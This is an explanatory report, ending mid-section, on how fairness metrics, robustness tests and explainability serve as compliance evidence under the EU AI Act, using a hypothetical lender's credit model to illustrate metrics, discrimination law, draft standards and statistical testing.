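# Bias mitigation, robustness testing and explainable AI as evidence of compliance with AI regulation

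## What do the rules require, and what would count as proof?

Bias mitigation, robustness testing and explainable AI are three families of techniques from machine-learning research that now also have a legal use. Bias mitigation changes a model's data, training or outputs so that its results differ less between groups of people. Robustness testing measures how well a model performs on inputs that are noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately altered. Explainable AI is a loose name for methods that give people reasons for a model's output. A company that builds an AI system for sensitive decisions increasingly has to show a regulator that the system is lawful, and results from these techniques are the obvious evidence to submit.

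The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has done the most to create this need. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a few practices, puts most of its requirements on high-risk systems, and leaves most systems with light duties or none. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring and hiring, or if it forms part of certain products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system (or has someone develop it) and brings it to market or into use under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system in its own work, has fewer duties.

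The AI Act is modelled on product safety law. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes that this sets it apart from earlier EU digital laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation. Under the product-safety model, legislators set broad goals, engineers in standards bodies work out the technical detail, and manufacturers show that their products meet the goals before selling them. This works well enough for lifts, because everyone agrees that the cable should hold. Much of the difficulty in applying the model to AI comes from disagreement about the goals themselves, such as what counts as a fair credit score.

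### A lender and its model

A hypothetical lender offers small consumer loans and has built its own model to decide who gets one. Because it both develops and uses the system, it is both provider and deployer. The model's training data consisted of records of 50,000 past loans, each with some facts about the borrower (income, existing debts, time in the current job, missed payments) and whether the loan was repaid. A learning algorithm adjusted the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely fitted those outcomes. The model gives each new applicant a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a higher estimated chance of repayment. The lender has set a threshold of 70, so it approves applicants who score 70 or more and refuses the rest.

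A model can do well on its training data by more or less memorising it, so the lender kept back the records of 2,000 other borrowers as test data. All of them got their loans under the lender's old rules, before the model existed, so the lender knows whether each one repaid, including those the model would have refused. Comparing the model's decisions with the real outcomes gives four cases. A true positive is a borrower whom the model would approve and who repaid, and a false positive is one whom it would approve but who did not repay. A false negative is a borrower whom the model would refuse but who repaid, and a true negative is one whom it would refuse and who did not repay.

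Half of the test borrowers belong to group A and half to group B. The groups differ in ethnic origin, a protected characteristic, which means that discrimination law forbids unequal treatment based on it.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers in the test data | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Repaid | 800 | 600 | 1,400 |
| Did not repay | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Model would approve | 800 | 600 | 1,400 |
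| True positives | 720 | 540 | 1,260 |
| False positives | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| False negatives | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| True negatives | 120 | 340 | 460 |

The model gets 1,720 of 2,000 cases right, an accuracy of 86%. The base rate, here the share of a group that repays, is 80% in group A and 60% in group B. These figures are for illustration. They are rounder than real ones, and the default rates are higher than most banks would tolerate.

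### What the Act requires of the model

Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended wording of Articles 8 to 15, which contain the technical duties.

Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to identify and evaluate the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, to take measures against them, and to keep doing so for as long as the system is in use. For the lender, the main risk is that the model refuses people who would have repaid, and does so along ethnic lines. Article 9(8) requires testing before the system goes into use, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A metric is a quantity to measure, such as accuracy. A threshold here is a pass mark for that quantity, not the score of 70 that separates approvals from refusals. Because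 the provider must set the pass mark in advance, it cannot quietly lower it after seeing the results. But the provider still chooses the mark, so the lender's model, at 86%, would pass if the lender had chosen 85% and fail if it had chosen 90%.

Article 10 deals with data. Data sets must be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the deployer will use the system. Under Article 10(2)(f) the provider examines them for biases that could harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and under 10(2)(g) it takes "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" what it finds. The article singles out cases where a system's outputs shape its later inputs. Lending is one: a person whom the model refuses never produces a repayment record, so the next round of training data contains nobody like them. (A separate provision, Article 4a, allows the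 use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this work, under strict conditions.)

A narrow reading of Article 10, under which a provider must address bias in its data sets but not in its model's decisions, looks weak because those data sets include test data and Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights wherever they arise. Still, neither article specifies which comparison between groups a provider should make. The lender's model would approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. Among borrowers who repaid, it would approve 90% of each group, so there is no gap. A lender could choose either comparison in advance as its metric, and Article 10 gives no basis for preferring one to the other.

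Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". In lending, this requirement serves the loan officer using the system; a refused applicant's right to an explanation rests on other provisions. Instructions for use must state the system's expected accuracy and robustness. They must also cover its performance for particular groups "when appropriate", and its technical capacity to explain its outputs "where applicable". These qualifiers leave providers a lot of room. For example, a provider whose system has no explanation feature could argue that the last item does not apply, so long as staff can interpret the score in some other way.

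Article 14 covers human oversight. The people in charge of the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine. The article mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" without naming any.

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that come from its surroundings. The article is more specific about security and lists particular attacks, including data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately to make the model get them wrong. In the lender's case, an applicant might learn which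 harmless-looking change to a form raises a score from 68 to 71. The provider must guard against such attacks only "where appropriate", and the article sets no required level of protection. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests the legislators knew there was no agreed way to measure the levels they were requiring.

The Act does not specify a fairness metric, a robustness score or an explanation method. There is a reasonable case for this, because the same articles cover credit scoring, exam marking, border control and medical devices, and an accuracy of 86% could be acceptable in one of these and unacceptable in another. Figures written into a statute also become outdated. The drawback is that each provider chooses its own tests and pass marks, so two lenders with identical models can truthfully report different results, one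 a pass and the other a fail.

### Who checks, and against what

Conformity assessment is the Act's procedure for proving compliance, and it relies on the technical documentation. Under Article 11, the provider must draw up this documentation before the system goes on the market, in a form that demonstrates compliance. Annex IV lists the required contents, which include the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts, the reasons why the performance metrics suit the system, and dated and signed test reports. Bias and robustness tests enter the legal process through this documentation.

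For most uses on the Annex III list, the provider then assesses itself. Under the procedure in Annex VI, it verifies its own quality management system, examines its own documentation against the requirements, and checks that it developed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. Among the listed uses, outside assessors, whom EU law calls notified bodies, currently deal only with biometric systems, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. No outsider needs to look at the lender's file before the first loan decision, though a national authority may ask for it afterwards. For AI in regulated products, the procedure follows the law on that product.

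Providers assessing themselves against such open wording would have to guess what it requires, and harmonised standards are meant to supply the missing detail. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to conform with the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities to disprove conformity". Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that chooses another solution must describe it in the documentation and justify it without the presumption.

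Suppose that a cited bias standard prescribed comparing approval rates among people who repay, and the lender reported 90% for both groups. An authority that thought the model unfair would have to show why that result was not good enough, whereas without the standard the lender would have to show why it was. The weight of the same result as proof therefore depends partly on which method a standards committee chose.

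The committee is Joint Technical Committee 21 of CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. Seven Commission officials follow its meetings as observers and counsellors, but they do not draft. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that it reviews a finished standard against the law before citing it and cannot otherwise interfere with the technical content. After citation, Parliament or a member state can object formally, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference. The inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, which called the committee unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies, and wanted the experts' affiliations made public. The complaint had some effect, as the Ombudsman announced on 27 November that it had asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards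 more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The complaint has more force for a standard on bias than it might for one on cable strength, because a standard on bias involves choices about who is harmed by a model's mistakes.

### One standard so far

The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, but the committee missed both that deadline and an extension to August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted a measure to speed up the work, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. It allows a draft that gets a positive result in its public enquiry to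 skip the formal vote, with comments from the enquiry going into the next version. If the bias draft takes that route, providers may already be relying on the text critics objected to by the time it is revised.

European Union lawmakers instead passed an amending regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They cited delays in standards and in setting up national authorities. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including the lender's, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation also clarified a grace period, under which the new duties do not apply to a model the lender lawfully puts into use before the cut-off date until the model's design changes significantly. The recital on this point does not settle whether retraining the model on fresh loans would count as such a change.

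The first citation, on 14 October 2026, was for EN 18286, a quality management standard that CEN and CENELEC had adopted in July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that the standard relates to Article 17, which covers how a provider organises itself. The lender can use the standard to show that it has a procedure for testing bias and someone responsible for it, but this creates no presumption that the model passed a good test.

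The other standards were still in development at the end of the year. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026), a commentary of 8 December, describes them that way and mentions no second citation. The table lists the drafts from *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, beside the articles on the same subjects.

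| Article | Subject | Standard | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, enquiry from May 2026 |
| 10 | Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft, open for comment from October 2026 |
| 10 | Quality of data sets | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| 13 | Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| 14 | Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
| 15 | Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
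| 17 | Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |

None of the main drafts on the Luxembourg sheet has robustness in its title, although the Commission's request covers it. If standards do not arrive, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity.

### "Appropriate", "state of the art", "acceptable"

Until those drafts become cited standards, and to some extent afterwards, providers have to work with the Act's adjectives, such as "appropriate". What counts as "appropriate" always depends on something outside the test, usually the system's intended purpose. An accuracy of 86% might be appropriate for €500 loans that a person can easily get elsewhere but not for mortgages, even though the test report would look the same.

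Article 8(1) requires providers to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art on AI". In product regulation, "state of the art" usually means established good practice, so providers don't have to adopt the latest research results. But it is hard to defend leaving out a check that every competent competitor runs. International standards help to show what is established. The Luxembourg sheet lists published documents on treating unwanted bias (ISO/IEC TS 12791), assessing the robustness of neural networks (the ISO/IEC 24029 series) and explainability (ISO/IEC TS 6254). Following them creates no presumption of conformity, but a provider can cite them in its argument. The state of the art also changes, so a file that looked thorough in 2027 may look incomplete a few years later.

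Residual risk is the risk that remains after the provider has taken its measures. Article 9(5) requires that it be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The provider must first design risks out as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Article 9(4) adds that requirements can conflict and that the provider should strike a balance. For example, a change that narrows the gap between groups A and B may reduce accuracy, and the Act doesn't specify how much accuracy loss is acceptable for a given reduction in the gap.

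A test result can therefore support a finding of compliance but cannot replace one. The lender's table, which covers 2,000 past borrowers, shows that the model would have refused 60 of the 600 borrowers in group B who repaid. To conclude from this that "the residual risk is acceptable", someone has to argue that future applicants will resemble those borrowers, that refusing one in ten borrowers who would repay is tolerable for this kind of loan, and that no feasible design would have done better. More testing can help assess whether future applicants will be similar and whether a better design is feasible, but it cannot determine how many wrongly refused people are too many. The provider makes that judgement first, more often than not in its own favour, and an authority may later disagree.

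Meeting the AI Act's requirements also does not guarantee compliance with other laws. If a refused applicant from group B sues for discrimination, the court will apply discrimination law, and a presumption of conformity with the AI Act will not determine whether the refusal was lawful.

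## What does a bias test measure?

A bias test compares a model's results for different groups of people. The lender's first table is a poor basis for one because it includes only people who passed the old lending rules, and the model will also score people those rules would have turned away. Suppose the lender runs a trial in which it lends to everyone who applies for a few months, whatever their score, and then waits to see who repays. This is expensive, but it shows whether applicants who would otherwise have been refused repay their loans. The trial covers 1,000 applicants from each group, and the lender records what the model would have decided with its threshold of 70.

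| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Repaid | 800 | 500 |
| Did not repay | 200 | 500 |
| Repaid, and the model would approve | 720 | 450 |
| Did not repay, and the model would approve | 40 | 100 |
| All approvals | 760 | 550 |

In both groups, the model would approve 90% of the people who repaid and 20% of those who did not. Whether that makes it fair depends on the fairness metric, the number the lender uses to compare the groups.

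### Six fairness metrics

The formulas below use the four cases from the lender's first table: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN).

| Metric | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) ÷ all applicants, equal across groups | 76% | 55% |
| Impact ratio | a group's approval rate ÷ the highest group's rate, close to 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
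| Equal opportunity | TP ÷ (TP + FN), equal across groups | 90% | 90% |
| Equalised odds | as for equal opportunity, and also FP ÷ (FP + TN), equal across groups | 90% and 20% | 90% and 20% |
| Predictive parity | TP ÷ (TP + FP), equal across groups | 94.7% | 81.8% |
| Calibration | of the people with score s, s% repay, in every group | needs the scores | needs the scores |

Demographic parity treats credit as a good that should reach each group in equal proportion. It appeals most to people who distrust the repayment records, for instance because group B was charged higher interest in the past and defaulted more often as a result. The impact ratio compares the same approval rates by dividing them instead of subtracting, which matters when approvals are rare. Approval rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point, but their impact ratio is 0.5.

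Equal opportunity relies on the repayment records being correct. It requires the model to approve the same share of people who would repay in each group, because they deserve the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. This share is the true positive rate (TPR). Equalised odds also requires the groups to have the same false positive rate (FPR), the share of defaulters that the model approves, so that both kinds of mistake occur at the same rate in both groups. In lending, a false positive costs the lender money and can leave the borrower with a debt they cannot pay.

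From the loan officer's perspective, an approval should be equally reliable for both groups. Predictive parity therefore requires both groups to have the same positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of approved applicants who repay. Calibration applies the same idea to the score, so about 75% of the applicants who score 75 should repay in each group. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity if, for example, many approved applicants in group A score 95 while most in group B score 75.

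The lender's model passes equal opportunity and equalised odds, but fails demographic parity and predictive parity. The model is too strict with group B if judged by approval rates, but too lenient if judged by the reliability of its approvals, because 18% of the people it would approve in group B default, against 5% in group A. Fixing one failure makes the other worse. To reach a 76% approval rate in group B, the lender would have to approve 210 more people, of whom at most 50 would repay, and the group's PPV would drop to 66% or lower.

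### Why a model cannot pass them all

A better model would not remove the conflict unless it were close to perfect. Write p for the base rate, the share of a group that repays. Then, for each group:

approval rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

This gives an approval rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 for group A and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 for group B. If both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, their approval rates can match only when their base rates match or when TPR equals FPR. When TPR equals FPR, the model approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers, so it is no better than chance at telling them apart.

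The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova derived a similar result for predictive parity in 2017. In a group of N people there are N × p × TPR true positives and N × (1 − p) × FPR false positives. By the definition of PPV, the false positives divided by the true positives equal (1 − PPV)/PPV. Combining these and solving for FPR gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The factor p/(1 − p) is the odds of repayment, which are 4 to 1 in group A and 1 to 1 in group B. If the lender required the same PPV and TPR for both groups, the FPR in group A would have to be four times that in group B. The same effect appears among the lender's earlier test borrowers, whose base rates were 80% in group A and 60% in group B. TPR and PPV were both 90% in each group, but the model would have approved 40% of the defaulters in group A and only 15% in group B. The conflict disappears if the base rates are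 equal, or if the model approves no defaulters, which makes FPR zero and PPV 100%.

In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a theorem about scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. It involves three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, people who repay have the same average score across groups, and people who default have the same average score across groups. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, meaning that every applicant gets a score of 0 or 100 and the score is always right.

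To prove this, write scores as fractions from 0 to 1, and let y be the average score of repayers and x the average score of defaulters, both the same across the two groups. Calibration means that the average score in a group equals its base rate p, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). This gives x = 4(1 − y) for group A and x = 1 − y for group B. Both can be true only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

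The theorem concerns average scores, so the lender's model could be calibrated and still have equal error rates at the threshold of 70. The average scores of repayers or of defaulters would then differ between the groups, and the error rates would probably become unequal if the lender moved the threshold.

These results rule out only exact equality, so citing them to dismiss fairness testing, as people sometimes do, overstates them. The size of the conflict depends on how far apart the base rates are, and the lender's conflict comes from a 30-point difference in repayment. If 78% of group B repaid instead of 50%, with the same error rates, the model would approve 76% of group A and 74.6% of group B, and the PPVs would be 94.7% and 94.1%. Gaps this small would fall within most tolerances a provider might set.

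The best-known real dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) recount both sides in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were rated higher-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. The developer answered that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. Both statements can be true when the groups' rates of reoffending differ. A "positive" in COMPAS is a high-risk rating, so the people harmed were the false positives, whereas in lending they are mostly the false negatives. A tester therefore has to work out whom each kind of error hurts before choosing a metric.

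### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU discrimination law does not use these metrics, though parts of it resemble them. The Race Equality Directive (2000/43/EC) covers services offered to the public, including the lender's loans, and distinguishes two forms of discrimination.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. As Meding (2025) points out in *It's complicated*, it requires no intent. The law allows only the exceptions it expressly lists. A model that took ethnic origin as an input and lowered scores because of it would be a clear case. The lender's model uses only facts such as income and missed payments, so a claimant would find direct discrimination hard to show.

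Facts like these can still correlate with ethnic origin strongly enough to act as proxies for it. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) describes how the Dutch tax authority's algorithm for spotting errors and fraud in childcare benefit claims used nationality as a risk factor and gave non-Dutch citizens higher risk scores. Tens of thousands of families were wrongly accused of fraud. Even such an explicit use of nationality is hard to classify as direct discrimination, because the Race Equality Directive excludes differences of treatment based on nationality.

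Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice would put people with a protected characteristic at "a particular disadvantage" compared with others. The practice is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary. Because the definition covers what a practice would do, it can apply before anyone has been harmed. Grazioso and colleagues observe that a fairness audit can therefore assess the disadvantage in advance.

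Different metrics would matter at different stages of a case against the lender. The claimant would start with the approval rates, 76% against 55%, to show a particular disadvantage. Such a disparity can be enough for a court to presume discrimination, and under Article 8 of the directive the lender would then have to prove that there was none. The lender would argue that it has a legitimate interest in avoiding bad loans, and cite the equal error rates as a sign that the model is no less accurate at recognising repayers in group B. The claimant could reply that the means were not necessary if another feasible model would have predicted defaults as well with a smaller gap. The approval and error rates cannot show whether such a model existed, because that requires a comparison with models the lender did not build.

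The directive sets no numerical threshold for a "particular" disadvantage. Its recitals allow national rules to let claimants prove indirect discrimination by any means, including statistics, and judges decide how much is enough.

The United States does have a numerical threshold, but only as a rule of thumb. Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, enforcement agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. The lender's impact ratio of 0.72 would fall below this threshold if the guidelines applied to lending. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. An employer with a low ratio can also defend its selection method as job-related.

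The rule may not keep even this status for long. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on hiring practices. That description fits the 1978 text. Withdrawal would not change the statute behind the guidelines, and software that flags ratios below 0.8 would presumably keep flagging them.

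### Can a metric settle the legal question?

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that the EU's legal test for discrimination cannot be built into software. They studied the case law of the EU's Court of Justice and found that the Court decides case by case which group is at a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, how serious the harm must be and what evidence is enough. Judges often rely on common sense and rarely set numerical thresholds. A developer would need fixed answers on all of these points, and the case law does not supply them. Wachter and her co-authors regard much of this flexibility as deliberate, because it lets the law respond to new forms of unequal treatment.

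The choice of group alone can change a result. Suppose that half of the repayers in each of the lender's groups are women. The model could approve 85% of the men and 95% of the women who repaid in group A, and 98% of the men and 82% of the women who repaid in group B. Equal opportunity would then hold exactly both between groups A and B and between men and women, with an approval rate of 90% in every case. Yet the model would refuse 18% of the women in group B who repaid, against 2% of the men. Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to secure a result. A tester can look for it by checking combinations of characteristics, but the number of combinations grows quickly and many contain too few people for a reliable rate. Meding adds that it is still unclear how far the Court of Justice recognises discrimination that appears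 only in such a combination.

Deciding which differences between applicants are legitimate is just as hard to automate. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a metric, conditional demographic disparity, to give courts and companies a common starting point. It compares a group's share of the refusals with its share of the approvals, first overall and then among people who are alike in some relevant respect. In the lender's trial, group B accounts for 65% of refusals and 42% of approvals. But the model might approve 90% of people who have been in their job for more than two years and 40% of everyone else, in both groups. If 720 people in group A and 300 in group B have that tenure, approvals still total 760 and 550, but there is no disparity within either tenure band.

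That might clear the lender, if time in a job is a fair ground for lending decisions. But if employers in the area have long been slow to give members of group B permanent contracts, the adjustment hides the disadvantage. Grazioso and colleagues argue more generally that conditioning on a proxy can mask a disparity, and that choosing which factors to condition on is a value judgement, much like objective justification in law.

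Other metrics are meant to avoid comparing groups. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues formalised, requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Somebody still has to define "similar", and the same disagreement arises over two applicants with equal incomes but different job tenure.

These are reasons not to let a metric decide whether a system discriminates, but Wachter and her co-authors do not object to using one as evidence. Statistics are often the only way to notice that an automated system puts a group at a disadvantage, because a refused applicant cannot see how it decided on anyone else. Napolitano describes a case in which simple percentages revealed such a disadvantage. The campaign group Global Witness found that Facebook's algorithm had shown job advertisements for preschool teachers in France to women 93% of the time and those for mechanics to women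 6% of the time, although the advertisements did not target either sex. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France both concluded that the delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory. Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected the French ruling and argued that the algorithm reaches the people most interested in each advertisement. Meta had to explain the disparity that the percentages showed, but deciding whether its explanation was good enough required a legal judgement.

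A failed test is stronger evidence here than a passed one. Grazioso and colleagues note that statistical parity neither establishes nor excludes discrimination. For example, the lender could approve 70% of each group but charge group B a higher interest rate, and a metric based on approvals would miss the difference. Credit decisions often have several tiers like this, but most fairness metrics assume two possible outcomes. Testers usually work around this by comparing one tier with all the others combined, which can hide differences among the others.

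### What the draft bias standard requires

Providers who want guidance on choosing a metric are waiting for prEN 18283, the draft standard on bias. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists it as a normative reference in the draft standard on data sets, so a provider that follows the data standard would also have to follow the relevant parts of the bias standard.

The official scope, published on the German standards institute DIN's project page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers "concepts, measures and requirements for assessment and treatment of bias". It extends to bias from both data and design choices in the algorithm, which fits the wider reading of Article 10. The scope also "includes" bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". In February, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) of the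 European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) described an earlier version that addressed bias the provider or deployer did not intend. Under that wording, a lender might have argued that a gap its specification accepted was outside the standard. The word "includes" makes that argument harder, but a definition of bias that did not refer to the provider's wishes at all would be safer.

Napolitano gives the fullest public account of the draft's requirements. A provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. That list is longer than the ones in the discrimination directives and includes language, birth and property. Property is awkward for credit scoring, which sorts people partly by what they own. For each risk, the provider then chooses a metric, justifies the choice and sets its tolerances before testing. It records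 all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation. The draft acknowledges that a provider cannot optimise all the metrics at once.

The draft also requires proof that a system is within tolerance. Suppose the lender has set a tolerance of five percentage points for the difference in true positive rates. It would have to show that the difference is smaller than five points, not merely fail to find a larger one. This stops a provider from passing by testing too few people, since sampling error makes small tests inconclusive. The draft requires testing of the data and the system's output, such as the model's approvals, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes, such as how the borrowers fared afterwards.

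Davis and Schmidt (2025) warned in *Standardised bias?* that a standard on bias could turn out too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of systems and values it has to cover. They also doubted whether a technical body has the legitimacy to settle such questions. The committee seems to have found the task difficult. Davenport (2025), the convenor of the working group drafting the bias standard, included a June 2025 outline of it in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* and marked the section on measures of bias "help welcomed". The draft prescribes a procedure and leaves the choice of metric to the provider.

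The procedure constrains the lender but lets it choose which risks to name. It could name the wrongful refusal of people who would repay, choose equal opportunity with a tolerance of five points, and pass with 90% in both groups. Or it could name unequal access to credit, require an impact ratio of at least 0.8, and fail with 0.72. Because the draft requires a metric for each risk, a lender that listed both would have to report both results, and an authority could ask a lender that left out access to credit why it did so. How much the standard achieves will depend on how hard authorities question such omissions, because a provider can easily choose the metric it expects to pass. Applicants will not be able to question the omissions themselves because, as Napolitano notes, only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile.

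## How far can the numbers from a bias test be trusted?

The lender's impact ratio of 0.72 came from a trial with 1,000 applicants in each group. If the lender had tested only 40 applicants from group B and approved 22 of them in the trial, the approval rate would still be 55%, but a sample that small could easily come from a population with quite a different rate. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. Here it runs from about 40% to 70%. Even if we treat group A's 76% as exact, the impact ratio could lie anywhere between 0.52 and 0.93, so the lender cannot tell whether it is above or below 0.8. With 1,000 applicants, the range is 0.68 to 0.76. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many people.

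### No significant difference is not equality

A conventional significance test assumes that the groups are equal and rejects that assumption only if the data would be very surprising under it. This suits a lender that would rather not find a difference. Suppose its model's true approval rates for applicants who would repay are 90% in group A and 80% in group B. The lender tests 100 applicants from each group, of whom 80 in A and 50 in B are repayers. At the usual 5% level, the test would miss the ten-point gap about two times in three. The lender could then truthfully report "no significant difference", and a smaller test would make that result more likely.

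*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) recommends equivalence testing instead, a method from drug regulation. It starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the firm must refute this with data. The tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap (90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at 5%). The model passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Any other result counts as "insufficient information", which is not a pass.

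The draft bias standard calls for this kind of proof. If the tolerance for the gap in true positive rates is five percentage points, the lender's full trial passes, because the observed gap is zero and the interval extends 2.8 points either way. A trial with 100 applicants from each group and the same observed gap would have an interval of about nine points either way, so the verdict would be insufficient information.

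This requires a larger test. Even the full trial is only just big enough: a model with no gap would still fail about one time in five, because chance alone sometimes produces an observed gap that is too large. To keep the same failure rate with a tolerance of two points, the lender would need about 6,250 applicants from each group. Because stricter tolerances require larger tests, providers have a defensible reason to choose loose ones.

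The type of test can also affect whether an audit detects a real gap. *FairTree* (2026) simulated audits of 500 people in which the smaller group had between 50 and 250 members. A permutation test had a low chance of detecting a real gap (low power) however the 500 were divided. A fluctuation test still had high power when the smaller group made up only 20% of the sample.

Auditors can also get the confidence interval wrong. The usual formulas for regression assume random noise in the outcome, but a pricing algorithm always returns the same price for the same customer. Huang and Hooker reanalysed quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, looking for rating factors that stood in for the racial make-up of a neighbourhood. The standard formula flagged none of the insurers. Their corrected formula found a statistically significant effect at all 34, and at 16 the effect was also large enough to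 pass their threshold for flagging. The quotes were for one standard driver in each postal area, so they are more useful for illustrating the method than as evidence against any insurer.

### Groups within groups

Checking combinations of characteristics quickly reduces the number of people in each group. The lender's trial contains 250 women in group B who repaid, and the model would approve 82% of them, with an interval of about 77% to 87%. Splitting them evenly into five age bands leaves 50 in each, and the interval for a band with the same approval rate runs from about 71% to 93%. If one in ten has a disability, that leaves five disabled women in each band, which is too few for a useful estimate of their approval rate.

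In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated when a disparity affecting a small subgroup becomes statistically significant. If a model refuses half of all applicants, it must refuse at least nine members of a subgroup of ten. If it refuses 90% of all applicants, the subgroup must have at least 35 members, all of them refused. They also trained and audited models on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data. For one small subgroup, the models would have failed a fixed fairness threshold of ten percentage points in roughly half of the splits and passed in the others. Their test, which widens the interval for small groups, found insufficient evidence of a disparity in every split.

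This is an improvement on a fixed threshold, but the test still assumes equality by default. It therefore finds no significant violation for a subgroup too small to test, and a careless reader of the technical documentation will mistake that for evidence that the system treats the subgroup fairly.

Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a perfectly fair model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The standard correction requires stronger evidence from each test, which lowers statistical power further. Collecting more data on small groups solves both problems, but if a subgroup makes up 2% of applicants, a tester who samples at random needs 50,000 applicants to find 1,000 of its members.

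### When nobody recorded the protected characteristic

So far the lender has known who belongs to which group. Many lenders do not, and in the United States the law generally bars them from asking about race outside mortgage lending. The usual workaround there is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to a group from their surname and address:

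P(group | surname, address) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(address | group)

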